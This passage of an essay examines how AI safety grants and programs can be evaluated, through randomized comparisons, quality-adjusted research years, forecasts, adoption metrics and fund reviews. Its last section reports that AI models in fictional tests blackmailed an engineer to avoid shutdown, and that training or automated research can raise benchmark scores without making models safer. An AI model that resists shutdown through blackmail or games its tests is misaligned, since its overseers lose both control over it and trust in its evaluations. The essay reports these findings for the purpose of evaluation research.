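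Other commenters wanted one randomized round. Kidd replied that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that a weaker cohort would waste scarce time. These are real drawbacks of randomizing, but they don't rule out following up past applicants. As of 2026, none of the 17 programs had published such a comparison. ML4Good did publish an impact assessment in response to the audit, and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

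The same approach could work for funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalized versions of grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, so its managers evidently know which cases were close. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted half of the applications it didn't reject immediately. If 50 accepted and 50 rejected applications were close calls, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference in the projects' success rates only if it was at least about 28 percentage points.

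### Quality-adjusted research years

A count of researchers treats a professor and an undergraduate as equal. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, commissioned models that instead used quality-adjusted research years, which weight each year of work by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the research. In simplified form:

research years gained = N × (p₁ − p₀) × Y × Q

N is the number of participants, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of doing safety research with and without the program, Y is the number of years they would spend on it, and Q is the quality weight.

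*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applied the models to a prize competition and to a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It tentatively found that these programs compared favorably with paying researchers directly. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covered a course, a university group, research stipends and a fellowship, and counted only benefits to technical research.

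Cheap events can easily look excellent in such a model. Suppose 300 people attend a $10,000 social event, and each becomes half a percentage point more likely to spend ten years on safety research. With a quality weight of 1, the event produces 15 research years, or 1,500 per $1 million. If 5 percent would have entered the field anyway, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attendees and as many non-attendees to detect a change that small. The result therefore depends on a guess about p₁ − p₀.

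The quality weights are also guesses. In the models, five years of funding was worth 87 adjusted years for a scientist and 8 for a PhD student. Because the code was published, one reader could search it for the roughly tenfold difference in ability, and asked about it in the discussion under *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* after finding every such parameter set to one.

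Commenters on Arb Research's assessment applied the same unit to AI Safety Camp. For their starting figure, they assumed that each new researcher would do ten full years of work. A reply under the post then changed the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten full years per new researcher | 333 |
| Later years discounted by 20% a year | about 150 |
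| Only half become scientists, and others count for nothing | about 75 |
| New researchers take three years to start | about 38 |

None of the changes is extreme, but together they cut the result by almost 90%. The unit is still useful for comparing two courses that recruit similar students, because most of these assumptions would affect both equally. But it doesn't measure whether the research lowers risk. Kidd notes that people in the field still disagree about whether one of its most widely used techniques, training models on human ratings, has been good or bad for safety.

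### Expert ratings and forecasts

Funders could ask experts which people and projects are good. Thomas-Walters describes one check of this approach, which compared a senior researcher's early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers with the same person's later ratings. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. The two junior researchers who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If experts often miss the strongest people, that is a problem for funders who count on a few large successes, though one person's ratings of 60 people are limited evidence.

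Forecasts are easier to score, provided they concern something observable. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast, for example, whether a grantee will hire on time, whether it will deserve renewal, and whether a trusted expert will think its work "very good" after two years. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that only 13 percent of these forecasts looked four or more years ahead. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes and usually scored their own. A good record on such questions suggests that grantmakers know their grantees, but it is weak evidence that they judge catastrophic risk well. Past attempts at forecasting ten or more years ahead don't help much either, because many were too vague to score, as *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found.

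In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, tried to forecast what a donation would change. Its AI system estimated the chance that outsiders would act on a project's new work by the end of 2028, first if the donor gave nothing and then if the donor gave the full amount requested. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, covers 18 proposals, including these four.

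| Organization | Outcome | Request | Chance without | Chance with | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers in G7 countries outside the US on its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Transluce | Two labs or safety institutes document its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
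| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |

The forecasts directly estimate what a grant would change, which most other proxies don't. For example, the forecast gain for Timaeus is small because it has already merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. But the last column can't rank the four, because their outcomes are not equally valuable. Nobody will be able to check the forecast difference for any one proposal, since the donor will either fund it or not. A funder could test the method by choosing at random among proposals it liked equally and comparing the funded and unfunded groups in 2028, but with 18 proposals it could detect only a very large effect.

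### Adoption and later funding

FutureSearch chose adoption as its outcome because it expects outsiders to put effort only into work they find valuable. Adoption is also more clearly connected to safety than a job or a publication is, since a test can't make a model safer unless the model's developer uses it.

Public records of adoption are incomplete, however. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* says that many labs and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, but official reports rarely name the makers of such tools. A grantee that wanted a higher score could also spend its time seeking citations instead of improving the tools. ControlAI's measure, by contrast, can overstate influence, because a lawmaker can sign a statement and then do nothing.

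Passing a law isn't enough either. Founders Pledge warns that regulators with the legal authority to test the most advanced models still lack the capacity to look for the most important dangers, and that governments can later dismantle these institutions. An evaluator could instead count how many models a regulator tested, what problems it found, and how often the developer changed something as a result. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether the developer would have found the problems itself.

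Manifund, a small grant platform, reviewed its 2023 grants mostly by looking at how much funding the recipients raised later. *Regranting in 2026* calculates that if Manifund's early $143,000 grant to Timaeus had been an investment in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on such grants in total. It also lists grants whose results other people use. Neuronpedia, which received its first funding from Manifund, builds tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to study the inside of models. Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, had already raised $2 million elsewhere when Manifund's grants arrived.

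Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of the whole program, because it expects most of the value to come from a small number of grants. That reasoning is sound if the successes are real. But the 53-fold gain measures what other funders decided to pay, and those funders face the same uncertainty about risk as Manifund. The Dutch study also suggests that an early grant attracts later money even when the winner is no better than the runner-up. Manifund was raising money when it published the review, and it chose which successes to feature.

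### Looking back at a whole fund

Reviewing every grant in a period avoids that kind of selection. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) examined two rounds of grants at least two years after the fund made them, mainly by searching quickly for what each grantee had produced. Sempere left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and rated the other 23 against what one might have expected of them.

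| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. If all six unknown cases were also successes, the share would be 74 percent. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but learned by following up that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

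One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after sharing the credit with other donors. Sempere acknowledged that the value depends mainly on whether the videos lead viewers to become researchers or donors, which remained unknown. The review therefore shows whether grantees did roughly what they had promised. Sempere found the overall success rate disappointing but thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks. Nobody can tell whether the fund took suitable risks or was careless without a measure of how good the successes were.

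Much of the most detailed evidence may be private. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in depth several times without publishing the results. He would welcome a GiveWell for AI safety but doubts that evaluators without deep knowledge of the field could judge grants well, since near-term measures can mislead. Critics in the same discussion replied that measuring impact is a separate skill, and that a funder's private review of its own grantee cannot replace an independent one. Publishing the internal reviews would let outsiders judge at least part of this dispute. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a new project to create a public database of funding opportunities with signals of trust from experts. The database would make opinions easier to compare but would not by itself measure results.

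### Tests of how models behave

Measurements of AI models come closest to a trial, because researchers can train copies of a model with and without a safety method and compare them, but the measurements are easy to misread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found a year earlier. In fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

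The team compared two sets of training data. One had about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of situations much like the test. The other had about 3 million tokens of an assistant giving thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Both reduced misbehavior on the test about equally. But in a separate automated audit covering other situations, the model trained on advice did better, while the test-like data brought no such improvement. A funder who saw only the test scores would have rated the two methods equally.

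As in CAST, the treatment improved the measure without improving what the measure stood for, though here nobody found that it made matters worse. Unlike in CAST, the researchers could discover this within the same project, by looking at behavior they had not trained on. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to check a wide range of behavior. Two models given identical final training in good behavior adopted different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier.

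A funder could build this check into a grant by paying a second team to write tests that the grantee never sees. If a method cuts bad behavior by 60 percentage points on the public test and 15 on the hidden one, only a quarter of the gain has carried over. Keeping tests hidden will matter more as AI systems take over the research, because a system that can try many approaches quickly will find more ways to raise a score without making a model safer. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Claude working on its own to train other models to score better on public benchmarks.

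Hidden tests don't measure what a grant changed, because AI companies fund much of this research themselves. Kutasov and most of the team work at Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to fix the problem. A method counts as an effect of a grant only if it reaches developers sooner than they would have found it. Estimating how much sooner requires the same kind of guess as the nine years in GiveWell's pesticide model.

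However, evaluators can compare test scores with how models behave after release. If the models that deceive people most often in tests also do so most often in ordinary use, the test predicts at least that harm. This comparison works only for failures that happen often enough to measure, so it could validate a test for everyday deception long before anyone could validate one for a catastrophe.
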